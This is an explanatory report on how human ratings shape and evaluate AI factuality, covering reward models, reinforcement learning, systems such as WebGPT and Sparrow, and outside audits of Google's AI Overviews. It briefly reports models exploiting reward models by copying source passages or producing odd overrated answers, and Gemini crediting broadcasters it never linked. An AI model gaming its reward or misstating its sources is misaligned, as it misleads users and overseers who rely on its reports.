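This assumes that raters' mistakes are random. If a common misconception lowers the true answer's share to 40%, the gap becomes −0.41, and collecting more ratings only makes the reward model more likely to score the wrong answer higher.

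### Using the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the language model write several answers and show the user the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-*n* or reranking. Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT write 64 answers to each question, and raters preferred the top-scoring one to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. For GopherCite, choosing from 64 answers raised the share of short answers that were plausible and supported from 50.4% to 80.0%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of 0.41 in favour of the true answer works as well as a gap of 1.10, as long as nothing else in the scores outweighs it. The drawback is that the model has to write dozens of answers to every question, and each additional answer helps less than the one before.

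Developers can also use the scores to decide when a model should not answer. Menick and colleagues had GopherCite reply "I don't know" if even its best answer scored below a threshold. When they set the threshold so that GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, over 90% of its short answers and over 80% of its longer explanations were plausible and supported.

Reinforcement learning makes training more expensive but adds nothing to the cost of each answer. The usual goal is to make the average value of this expression as large as possible:

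*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*))

The prompt is *x*, the answer is *y*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score. The model being trained writes that answer with probability π(*y*|*x*), and a copy saved before reinforcement learning began writes it with probability π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*). The second part of the expression penalizes the model for moving away from the saved copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might write the same high-scoring answer every time, or find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

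The penalty makes the size of the gap matter. If training reached the best solution, it would multiply the odds of A against B by exp((*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β). Suppose β is 0.5 and the model starts out equally likely to write the true answer or the false one. With a gap of 1.10, the odds become 9 to 1, and the model writes the true answer 90% of the time. With a gap of 0.41, the odds become 2.25 to 1, and it writes the true answer 69% of the time. Engineers could lower β to make up for a weak signal, but this would also magnify the effect of every flaw in the reward model.

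Early results for reinforcement learning were less impressive than those for reranking. Raters preferred the WebGPT version trained with reinforcement learning to the imitation-only version 58% of the time, but combining it with best-of-64 added little. On short questions, reinforcement learning raised the share of GopherCite's first answers that were plausible and supported from 50.4% to 60.9%. With 64 answers to choose from, the version without reinforcement learning did better, at 80.0% against 74.8%, but the comparison used only 115 questions, so the difference could be chance. On longer explanations, the version with reinforcement learning did better.

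Both teams suspected that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves the reward model fewer distinct answers to choose from. Nakano and colleagues also point out that WebGPT's browsing is unpredictable. A model that makes 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model can score what each attempt found.

### What the early systems achieved

These systems differed in their tasks and data, and their headline results measure different things:

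| System | Task | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (OpenAI, 2021) | Long answers with quotations found by browsing | About 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons | Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time |
| LaMDA (Google, 2022) | Open conversation with access to search | 40,000 turns with search queries and rewrites; 9,000 turns with correct-or-incorrect labels | Sources supported 73.2% of responses that made claims about the world |
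| GopherCite (DeepMind, 2022) | Answers with a quotation | 33,242 rated pairs | Raters found 80% of short answers and 67% of longer ones plausible and supported |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | General instructions | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000 | It made up information in 21% of answers to tasks with a supplied text, against 41% for GPT-3 |
| Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022) | Conversation with optional search | Choices among four replies, with questions about evidence | Raters found 78% of replies with evidence plausible and supported |

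The best evidence of a gain in factuality comes from WebGPT. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. It beat GPT-3 on both measures at every model size. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to the search engine's filtering and to their instructions to raters, which called for trustworthy references. WebGPT still sometimes relied on very poor sources. For example, when asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

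GopherCite made no such progress. The original Gopher model, which was not trained on ratings, gave truthful and informative answers to 21.2% of TruthfulQA's questions, compared with 22.2% for GopherCite. The share of answers that were truthful, whether informative or not, fell from 31.0% to 22.4%, perhaps partly because GopherCite tried to answer nearly every question. Its training had rewarded answers with convincing quotations, and the system did not screen out unreliable pages. WebGPT's better result may be partly due to its instructions about sources, but the two systems also used different base models and search methods, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

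InstructGPT made up information about half as often as the original GPT-3. This is encouraging, because it had no search engine and its raters considered several things besides truthfulness when they ranked answers. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from reinforcement learning and how much from imitating the answers that raters wrote.

Sparrow's raters answered the most detailed questions about evidence. A rater first decided whether the chatbot should search the internet, then saw four replies, two with evidence and two without. For each reply with evidence, the rater judged whether it was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. For each reply without evidence, the rater judged whether quoted facts could have supported it. After making these judgements, the rater picked the best reply. That choice trained the reward model to assess the quality of the reply,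 the quality of the search, and whether to show evidence at all. Sparrow's decisions about when to show evidence matched raters' judgements over 90% of the time.

The 78% figure is for a version trained with reinforcement learning that chose from eight candidate replies. A version that had only imitated good replies, and also chose from eight, reached 76%. The margins of error were two to three percentage points, so Glaese and colleagues can't show that reinforcement learning improved support. They also checked whether replies were true, which few of these projects did, but the test was small and the judges had built the system. The judges researched the claims in 100 conversations and rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

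### One score per answer or one per sentence

InstructGPT's reward model gives one score to a whole answer. If nine sentences are right and one is wrong, a low score leads training to make all ten less likely. With enough ratings, the penalty concentrates on what low-scoring answers have in common, but this is a slow way to learn.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to mark specific errors in a language model's answers. The model, T5-large, used supplied passages to answer ambiguous questions. Raters highlighted each span of text that was incorrect or that they couldn't verify from the passages. They also marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and noted any information missing from the answer.

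Raters often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well about which sentences contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore turned the highlighted spans into a label for each sentence and trained a separate reward model to predict those labels. The model takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, and scores each sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The researchers call it a factuality reward model, but it measures groundedness, because it judges the answer against the passages. Two other reward models cover relevance and completeness.

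For example, a model asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes replies that it takes longer, which is false. In a second sentence, it gives the reason that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. A single reward model might give the whole answer −0.35. The separate models give −0.5 for factuality at the end of the first sentence and +0.5 at the end of the second, plus smaller rewards for relevance and completeness. Training can then discourage the false sentence and keep the true one.

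The same raters also compared pairs of answers in the usual way, so the researchers could train one model by each method:

| | One score per answer | One score per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' task | Compare four answers in pairs | Mark the errors in one answer |
| Raters' time per question | About 6 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| When the reward arrives | At the end of the answer | After each sentence |
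| Sentences with no predicted factual error after training | 78.1% | 81.6% |
| How often raters preferred the resulting answer | 24.5% | 30.5% |

Before either kind of training, 74.9% of sentences had no predicted error. Marking errors took raters no longer than comparing answers, because comparing meant reading four long answers. Marking errors also produced a clearer signal. The reward model trained on overall preferences predicted raters' choices 57.2% of the time, not much better than chance. The one trained to judge which of two answers was more complete was right 70.9% of the time.

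The gap between 78.1% and 81.6% is weak evidence by itself, because the reward model that produced the scores was also used to train one of the two systems. But raters who checked 200 answers also found fewer factual errors in that system's output. Its advantage in overall quality was small, and raters called 45% of the comparisons a tie.

With separate scores, engineers must also decide how much each quality matters. When Wu and colleagues gave relevance more weight, answers became shorter and the share of sentences with no predicted factual error fell to 76.0%. With less weight, answers grew longer and the share rose to 86.0%. The longer answers took more of their content from the passages, and without any relevance reward, the model copied large chunks of them. The factuality reward model may encourage copying, because many of its mistakes were on sentences that paraphrased the passages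 heavily. Similar copying explained Bing Chat's high citation precision in 2023.

Scoring each sentence also can't do much about a false impression created by sentences that are all true, since raters have no false span to highlight. The completeness reward might catch some cases, such as an answer that mentions Taylor and Burton's divorce but not their remarriage, if a rater notices the omission. The method also takes more setup, because engineers have to define the types of error for each new task and train a reward model for each type.

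### What recent model reports disclose

Reports on current models say much less about this stage of training. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes diverse datasets, a filter to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. It doesn't mention human ratings of any kind. The card's overview attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't say whether people or AI raters did the grading.

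Google discloses slightly more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" among the material used after the initial training. Google (2026) used the same phrase in a July summary of Gemini's training data, and Google DeepMind was no more specific about Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. The phrase could cover raters who checked sources carefully or raters who only chose the friendlier response. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of how open AI developers are, marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". Google's answer did not make clear whether its list of methods was complete.

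Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 covers training data in less than a page, listing public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as sources. Factuality gets more attention as a test result. In September, Anthropic reported that, with no sources to consult, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, but this doesn't show what training data led to the change.

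According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, Google reported that its open-weight Gemma models scored better on factuality, and no worse on other measures, when the training data included examples of attributing claims to a supplied text, hedging and refusing to answer. Kili argues that such examples require human judgement, but it has a commercial interest in that claim, and another model could have written or selected some of them.

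These gaps don't mean that companies have stopped using human ratings of factuality. Contractors were still comparing Gemini's answers for accuracy in late 2024, and Google still listed human-preference data in July 2026. But Google has said that raters' scores do not directly affect its models. Both statements could be true if the preference data come from different rating tasks, but the phrase "human-preference data" is too vague to show whether they do.

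## How are ratings used to evaluate AI search summaries, and what do outside checks find?

Companies also use ratings to decide whether a new version of a product is good enough to release. Google has explained this use more fully than the role of ratings in training. In November 2026 it published *Attribution and factuality in Search generative AI features*, which covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, a part of Google Search where people can ask a model longer questions and follow-up questions.

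### Google's own checks

In text that Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, Google describes automated systems that check an answer before it reaches the user. They compare its claims with web results, data feeds and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. They are also meant to withhold an answer on a sensitive topic when there is no reliable consensus.

Google runs further checks when it updates a model. Automated evaluations test whether each claim is supported by the material the model used and by the pages it links to. Google also runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. For every significant change, evaluators check samples of answers to verify that the linked pages support the text and give users useful context. Before releasing the change widely, Google shows the new version to some users and the old one to others (A/B testing). After the release, users can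 click a thumbs-down button or report an error, and Google decides whether action is "needed or feasible".

As Google describes the task, evaluators judge groundedness, meaning whether an overview's sources support what it says. An evaluator who did only this could approve the overview about Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog title. Benchmarks and comparison with other sources are therefore needed to find false claims.

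In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google reported that it had tested AI Overviews before launch with side-by-side analyses and its long-running programme for rating search results. Google said it reviews overviews for qualities including factuality, length, format and clarity, and that by March 2025 it had seen "major gains" in factuality. It did not quantify those gains in the paper or explain how many answers the evaluators check, how it weighs factuality against clarity, or how many unsupported claims would stop a release.

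When Google finds errors, it may show overviews for fewer queries, favour more authoritative pages as sources, or remove answers that break its policies. Google's examples of fixes do not include retraining the model on corrected answers, though the list may not be complete.

### Do ratings train the models or only measure them?

Google says contractors' ratings are used only for measurement. They "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", it told the Guardian in September 2025, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Raters, however, describe the job as training. One told the Guardian that her tasks included chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and that she pictured someone just diagnosed with the disease googling the information she was editing. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces the Guardian's article, which describes thousands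 of people teaching chatbots the right responses by correcting their mistakes.

GlobalLogic's teams edited and rewrote AI Overviews and Gemini answers as well as scoring them, according to Outlook Business's summary of a September 2025 WIRED report. The editing is a better clue that Google trained on this work than the word "training" is, because a company needs only scores to measure a product. Rewritten answers are natural material for supervised fine-tuning, but they could also serve as reference answers in later tests. The rewriting therefore doesn't prove that Google trained on the results, and raters can't see where the data goes.

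According to Business Standard (2025), internal documents cited in WIRED's report suggested that GlobalLogic was training a Google AI system that could take over the raters' work. Deccan Herald adds that dismissed workers feared this. These articles all rely on WIRED's reporting, so they don't corroborate one another, and they don't establish whether Google ever used such a system.

Google has similarly said of its older search ratings that raters don't directly affect any website's ranking. A former rater's account, Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, emphasizes the word "directly". Google has also acknowledged giving its algorithms "positive and negative examples of search results" from the same raters, so ratings can still affect rankings indirectly, though practice may differ for AI answers.

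Ratings can change a product even if no engineer trains a model on them. Suppose engineers build eight model versions whose average ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. Releasing the best-rated version raises the average rating by about 1.4 points. If they build the next eight versions from each winner, five releases raise the average rating by about seven points in total. This is the best-of-*n* method from the previous section, applied to whole models instead of single answers.

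Release decisions are a crude way to teach a model, though. Choosing one of eight versions provides at most three bits of information, the same maximum as three side-by-side comparisons, whereas WebGPT's reward model learned from about 21,500 comparisons. Choosing releases by their ratings would push a product towards whatever raters like in general, without showing the model which of its sentences were wrong.

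Human labels could have much more influence through an AI rater. People would label claims as supported or unsupported, and engineers would train the AI rater to predict those labels. It could then score far more answers than people could read. If engineers used the scores only in tests, the labels would affect the product only through release decisions. If they used the scores as rewards to train the product's model, the AI rater would effectively be a reward model, and the human labels would shape the product's answers almost as strongly as in ordinary RLHF.

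Google has disclosed part of such a process, saying it trained AI Mode with reinforcement learning that rewards statements likely to be accurate and backed by the model's inputs. It doesn't explain what system identifies those statements or whether human labels helped train that system. Google's statement to the Guardian could therefore be literally true even if ratings have a large effect on its answers.

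### What journalists found

Google publishes few of its internal results, so outsiders have to test the finished products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one such test with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. The questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from audiences' real searches. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

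The journalists rated each answer on five criteria, choosing "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it, so that later news couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The results, from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), differed widely between broadcasters:

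| Significant problem | All answers | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Opinions added or attributed to the broadcaster | 6% | 2% | 15% |

Sourcing is the criterion closest to groundedness, but it also covers answers with no links at all. In one odd failure, Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not, even though the lack of any mention doesn't support a denial.

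Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, mostly because of sourcing. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and in 54% it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, for example by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. When Canada's CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The test's design may have contributed, because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its sources. Few ordinary users make that request, so the 72% figure may overstate the sourcing problems they would see.

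The differences between broadcasters are too large to be chance. Each set of ratings covered around 120 answers. If every set had the same true rate of 45%, chance alone would typically spread the 23 sets (Finland's Yle rated answers in two languages) over about 18 percentage points, but the actual spread was 41. Some of this may be because assistants work better in some languages than in others, and some because certain journalists were stricter. Each broadcaster's journalists rated only that broadcaster's answers, so the results can't show how much each factor contributed. Project teams later checked every reported significant problem for evidence and correct classification, which would remove false alarms more reliably than it would find errors journalists had missed.

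The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier, and the share of answers with significant problems in its results fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The drop is probably too large to be chance, but it may not all be improvement. The organisers had to finalise the questions further in advance the second time, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. In the full study, 47% of answers about the earthquake's death toll had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

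The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). A Polish readership research organisation repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026 (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, 2026).

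The EBU study left out AI Overviews because Google often showed none for questions about current news. The study's results for Gemini are only a rough guide to AI Overviews, because these use a customised Gemini model and draw on Google's ranking systems.

### What AI raters found

Two later studies tested AI Overviews themselves, and both relied mostly on AI raters. Oumi, the startup that worked with the New York Times, used questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of difficult factual questions with short answers. Its software ran each question as a Google search and retried several times if no overview appeared. It then took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and collected the passages it cited. Oumi explains that it used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the overview was correct, and its own HallOumi++ to check whether the sources supported each sentence.

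Between Oumi's two tests, described in the first section, accuracy rose but support for the correct answers fell. The figures imply that the share of overviews both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. The method may have understated support. If HallOumi++ was given only the cited passage, a sentence would fail even if the rest of the page supported it. Oumi also sells tools for building such models, so it has a commercial interest in striking results.

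A Google spokesperson told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the study had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and didn't reflect what people really search for. The last point is fair, since few people type SimpleQA questions into Google, so the 91% accuracy in the second test is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary searches. But the objections don't explain the trend, because Oumi used the same benchmark both times and its errors would have affected both results. Google's complaint about AI grading also seems inconsistent, because its own automated evaluations check claims against sources, presumably using AI.

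Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis avoided the problem of unrealistic questions by running 55,393 searches that were trending on Google in March and April 2026. The searches produced 7,583 overviews. The AI rater, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split these into claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages that its overview cited. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports five kinds of verdict:

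| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*; a source reports the same |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m.; one source gives that time for 2025, another the ceremony's usual length |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film; one source dates it to 2023 and another to 2024 |
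| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; a source explains that it loops around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026; no source mentions AXS |

The last three make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers count as unsupported. The audit measures groundedness, so it doesn't show how many claims were false.

Some of the 11.0% comes from limits of the method. The researchers couldn't collect posts from YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which made up 14% of the links. If every doubtful claim in an overview with such a link were supported there, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the software saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category appeared to have support, compared with 95% in health. The university's summary, WashU (2026), therefore calls 11%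 an upper limit.

It isn't a firm limit, because the scoring was also generous in places. Counting vague support as a failure, as the strict "according to" test might, would raise the share to 15.4%. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. Grok was too lenient in the other two. One of those was among the 20 verdicts of clear support, and with so small a sample, the true error rate for that verdict could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. Grok gave that verdict to nearly 83,000 claims, so even a low error rate could mean many weakly supported claims were missed.

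The audit also found that the sites cited by overviews had higher credibility ratings, on average, than those on the first page of ordinary results. But the credibility of the sources had almost no correlation with whether they supported the claims (about 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). One of Google's remedies, favouring more authoritative pages, may make overviews more accurate, but it is unlikely to stop the model from adding things that those pages don't contain.

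### Why the figures don't match

| | EBU and BBC | Oumi | Washington University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 271 journalists | GPT-5 and HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1; two people checked samples |
| Product | Four AI assistants | AI Overviews | AI Overviews |
| Date | May–June 2025 | October 2025 and February 2026 | March–April 2026 |
| Questions | 30 about the news | 4,326 difficult factual questions | 55,393 trending searches, half of them about sport |
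| Main result | 45% of answers had a significant problem | 91% of answers were accurate, but 56% of those lacked full support | 11.0% of claims lacked support |

Readers can't use these percentages to rank the products or track changes between studies, because the studies judged answers differently. A journalist could overlook a trivial unsupported detail that HallOumi++ would count as a failure. A journalist could also mark down an answer for missing context, which neither AI-rated study measured.

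A share of answers, such as Oumi's 56%, can be much higher than a share of claims, as the first section explained. In the Washington University audit, overviews averaged 13 claims each, and 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, 78% of overviews would contain at least one, so the unsupported claims must be concentrated in some of the overviews. Readers can't tell whether an overview contains unsupported claims without opening the links.

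The most widely repeated number from these studies, tens of millions of wrong answers from Google every hour, is probably too high. It was reported by the Indian Express, which carried a version of the New York Times article. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, but this assumes that every search produces an overview. If 13.7% do, as the Washington University researchers observed, the number falls to about seven million. It may be lower still, because SimpleQA's questions are harder than most searches.

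An error rate also needs a baseline, such as the answers people would reach from ordinary search results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, compared six chatbots with four search engines on 30 questions built on foreign propaganda, such as why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Thirty deliberately misleading questions are a poor guide to everyday searches, but the larger studies didn't make this useful comparison.

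Outside checks cannot isolate what human ratings contribute to these products. An overview depends on the model, the pages Google retrieves and the rules for when an overview appears, and ratings may have influenced any of them. Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between Oumi's two tests, and nobody outside the company can tell whether better ratings contributed to the six-point gain in accuracy. Finding out would require comparing two versions that differ only in the ratings used to develop them. Google could run that comparison as an A/B test, but its November 2026 account includes no test results.

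## What happens when the rating rules are unclear or keep changing?

Companies rarely publish the guidelines their raters follow, so outsiders know about them mainly from leaked documents and from workers who talked to journalists, usually anonymously. The documents are good evidence of what companies told raters. The workers can describe the job, but complaints from a few of them can't show how common a problem is.

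### What companies told raters, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, people rating a Google chatbot, almost certainly Bard (now Gemini), told Insider that they often guessed which of two answers was better. According to Search Engine Land's summary of Insider's report, *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, raters had from 60 seconds to several minutes for each task. One rater complained of 60-second tasks that needed three hours of research.

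*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on interviews with six contract workers and on some of Google's instructions to raters, which Bloomberg saw in July 2023. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline. Google wanted answers free of "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", but told raters judging helpfulness to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and said they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one of Google's examples, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. In its guidelines, Google described this error as minor in the context of the question.

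That rule is defensible for scoring helpfulness, but it leaves the rater to decide which errors are minor. A wrong opening date for the Marley museum might be minor in a biography of the singer, but it ruins an answer to a question about the date. "Quick" is also vague. A rater who stops at the first search result and one who opens three pages may reach different verdicts, even though both followed the instructions.

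Google replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. It also disputed a claim by Ed Stackhouse, one of the few raters to speak under his own name, that an automated system flagged people for working too slowly. Workers told Alba that they could reach Google only through a comments box on each task, so they had no quick way to get a question about a rule answered.

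In December 2024, a rule change stopped GlobalLogic's Gemini raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise. TechCrunch, which saw the new guidelines, reported that raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. According to Engadget, they could skip a prompt only if a large part of the information was missing or if harmful content required a special consent form. One contractor had thought skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

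Google answered that raters also judge style and format, and that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy. The new rule may also help because, if raters skip hard prompts and nobody else rates them, the average score covers only the easy ones. The rule's effect depends largely on how engineers use the notes. They could discard non-experts' factual judgements and keep the rest. But if they average all the ratings together, a chemist's rating of a chemistry answer counts no more than the rating of a non-expert who liked its layout.

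In September 2025, raters told the Guardian that Google's guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. One worker's time for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Raters also described meetings to settle disagreements, in which the more domineering person tended to win. It's unclear from the article how many teams held such meetings. Google's reply, covered in the previous section, was about how it uses ratings.

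Workers outside Google have also complained about their instructions. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* quotes an AI worker who described vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training and unrealistic time limits. Its writer, who had rated answers for several other firms, also found the time too short.

The most recent account concerns OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. It draws on internal documents and an interview with someone who worked on the project. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, a contractor first sums up in a sentence what the user wants, then compares four answers, identifies at least three points that fit or break the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, and scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard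 to improve). Medical, legal and financial answers without sources get extra attention.

Project Lily's raters flag only obvious factual errors, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which infers that other teams check facts. A score of 7 from this project doesn't show that an answer is true, so an engineer who pooled these scores with a fact-checking team's would be mixing two measurements. One anonymous reviewer also said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. OpenAI's replies in these reports address privacy but not the guidelines.

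None of these accounts measures how many ratings were wrong, but a simple example shows that unclear or changing rules can make ratings unreliable even when every rater is careful.

### Two perfect raters and two rules

Two raters who never make a mistake can still disagree if they follow different versions of the guidelines. For example, a true sentence without a link might pass under one version and fail under a newer one. If a fifth of the sentences are true but have no link, and the raters agree about every other kind, they will disagree about 20% of sentences.

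Real raters make mistakes as well. Suppose each one independently gives the wrong label, under their own version of the rule, to a certain share of sentences:

| Each rater's error rate | Disagreement under the same version | Disagreement under different versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% | 20% |

Training that halves the error rate nearly halves disagreement between raters who use the same version of the rules. Between raters who use different versions, disagreement falls only from 31% to 26%, and it can't fall below 20%. A manager who sees the 26% might blame careless work and order more training, which would barely help. In a large pool split evenly between the versions, half of all random pairs share a version, so disagreement across the whole pool can't fall below 10%.

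Adding raters doesn't solve this problem. If three people rate a true sentence that has no link and the majority decides, the label depends on which version of the rules most of them happen to have.

A model trained on labels from both versions also learns the new rule poorly. Suppose a company has 40,000 sentence labels from the old version, which passes true sentences without links, and 10,000 from the new one, which fails them. If such sentences make up a fifth of each batch, 8,000 are marked "pass" and 2,000 are marked "fail". A model trained to predict the labels learns that a true sentence without a link has an 80% chance of passing, even though the new rule would fail it.

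Changing the rules also distorts test results. If 70% of a chatbot's sentences are true and linked, 20% are true and unlinked, and 10% are false, it scores 90% under the old version and 70% under the new one. A company that changed versions between two tests would see the score drop 20 points even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

A vague rule can have the same effects as a revised one. If the guidelines don't mention unlinked sentences, each rater has to decide how to treat them, and the company ends up with both versions of the rule in use at once. This is harder to fix than an official change because nobody has recorded which raters follow which version. Rules can also differ openly between stages of a project, as InstructGPT's did between training and evaluation.

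### Telling a bad rule from a careless rater

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026), by researchers from Apple and Harvard, distinguishes three causes of disagreement among raters. Raters may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, the wording of the rules may be ambiguous, or raters may hold different values. A majority vote doesn't show which cause is responsible. The paper points out that each needs a different remedy: better training and quality control for the first, clearer rules for the second, and a decision about whose views count for the third.

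One method uses a simple model to predict each rater's safety labels from the concepts in a text, such as a mention of ammunition. If the same concept affects two raters' predicted labels differently, the raters may be reading the rule differently. This avoids asking people to explain their decisions, which takes time and often produces inaccurate explanations. The method predicted the labels of AI raters with over 80% accuracy. It was designed for safety labels, and differences in values probably matter less when raters are checking whether a web page gives a certain date.

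An approach that takes less work is to check which texts people disagree on. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 AI models with people who had labelled texts for earlier studies. In the studies with more reliable human labels, when two people had given a text the same label, the models agreed with a third person at a rate of about 0.89. When the two people had disagreed, the rate fell to 0.66. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that had divided people.

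Ambiguous texts or ambiguous written rules probably explain this pattern better than carelessness alone. Careless raters would make mistakes on easy and hard texts alike, and their carelessness wouldn't explain why the models had trouble with the same texts. The figures can't show whether the texts or the rules were ambiguous, but a company could find out by rewriting a rule and giving the same texts to new raters.

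Statistics can also make rules look clearer than they are. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 trial items to find gaps in its guidelines, then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause of the remaining disagreement. But a rule with two readings would split the five people into two groups, as in the example of the unlinked sentence, so it wouldn't show up in the 1% figure.

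Flawed guidelines seem to be common in research. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of AI models, cites an analysis of human-evaluation guidelines from major language-technology conferences and journals. Of these guidelines, 77% had at least one of eight types of flaw, including ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and a failure to cover unusual cases. The eight types also include ethical oversights and inflexible instructions, so the share with ambiguous rules may be lower than 77%.

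### How much do better instructions help?

Researchers at Meta measured the effect of unclear rules while building *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of how well AI models judge answers about images (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025). Three people decided whether each answer was correct and which of two answers was better. In trial rounds, some raters marked answers down over details the image couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers told raters to focus on major, objective errors and to count major omissions too, so that "this is a photo of a person" would no longer pass as a detailed caption. They also explained what a major error in perception, reasoning or knowledge looks like.

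All three raters agreed about correctness on 75% of answers, up from 61%. For comparisons between answers, the reported rate of agreement rose from 63% to 75%. When three raters split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the share of rater pairs that disagreed about correctness fell from 26% to about 17%. Meta offered its experts $250 an hour, so low pay is unlikely to have caused the remaining disagreement.

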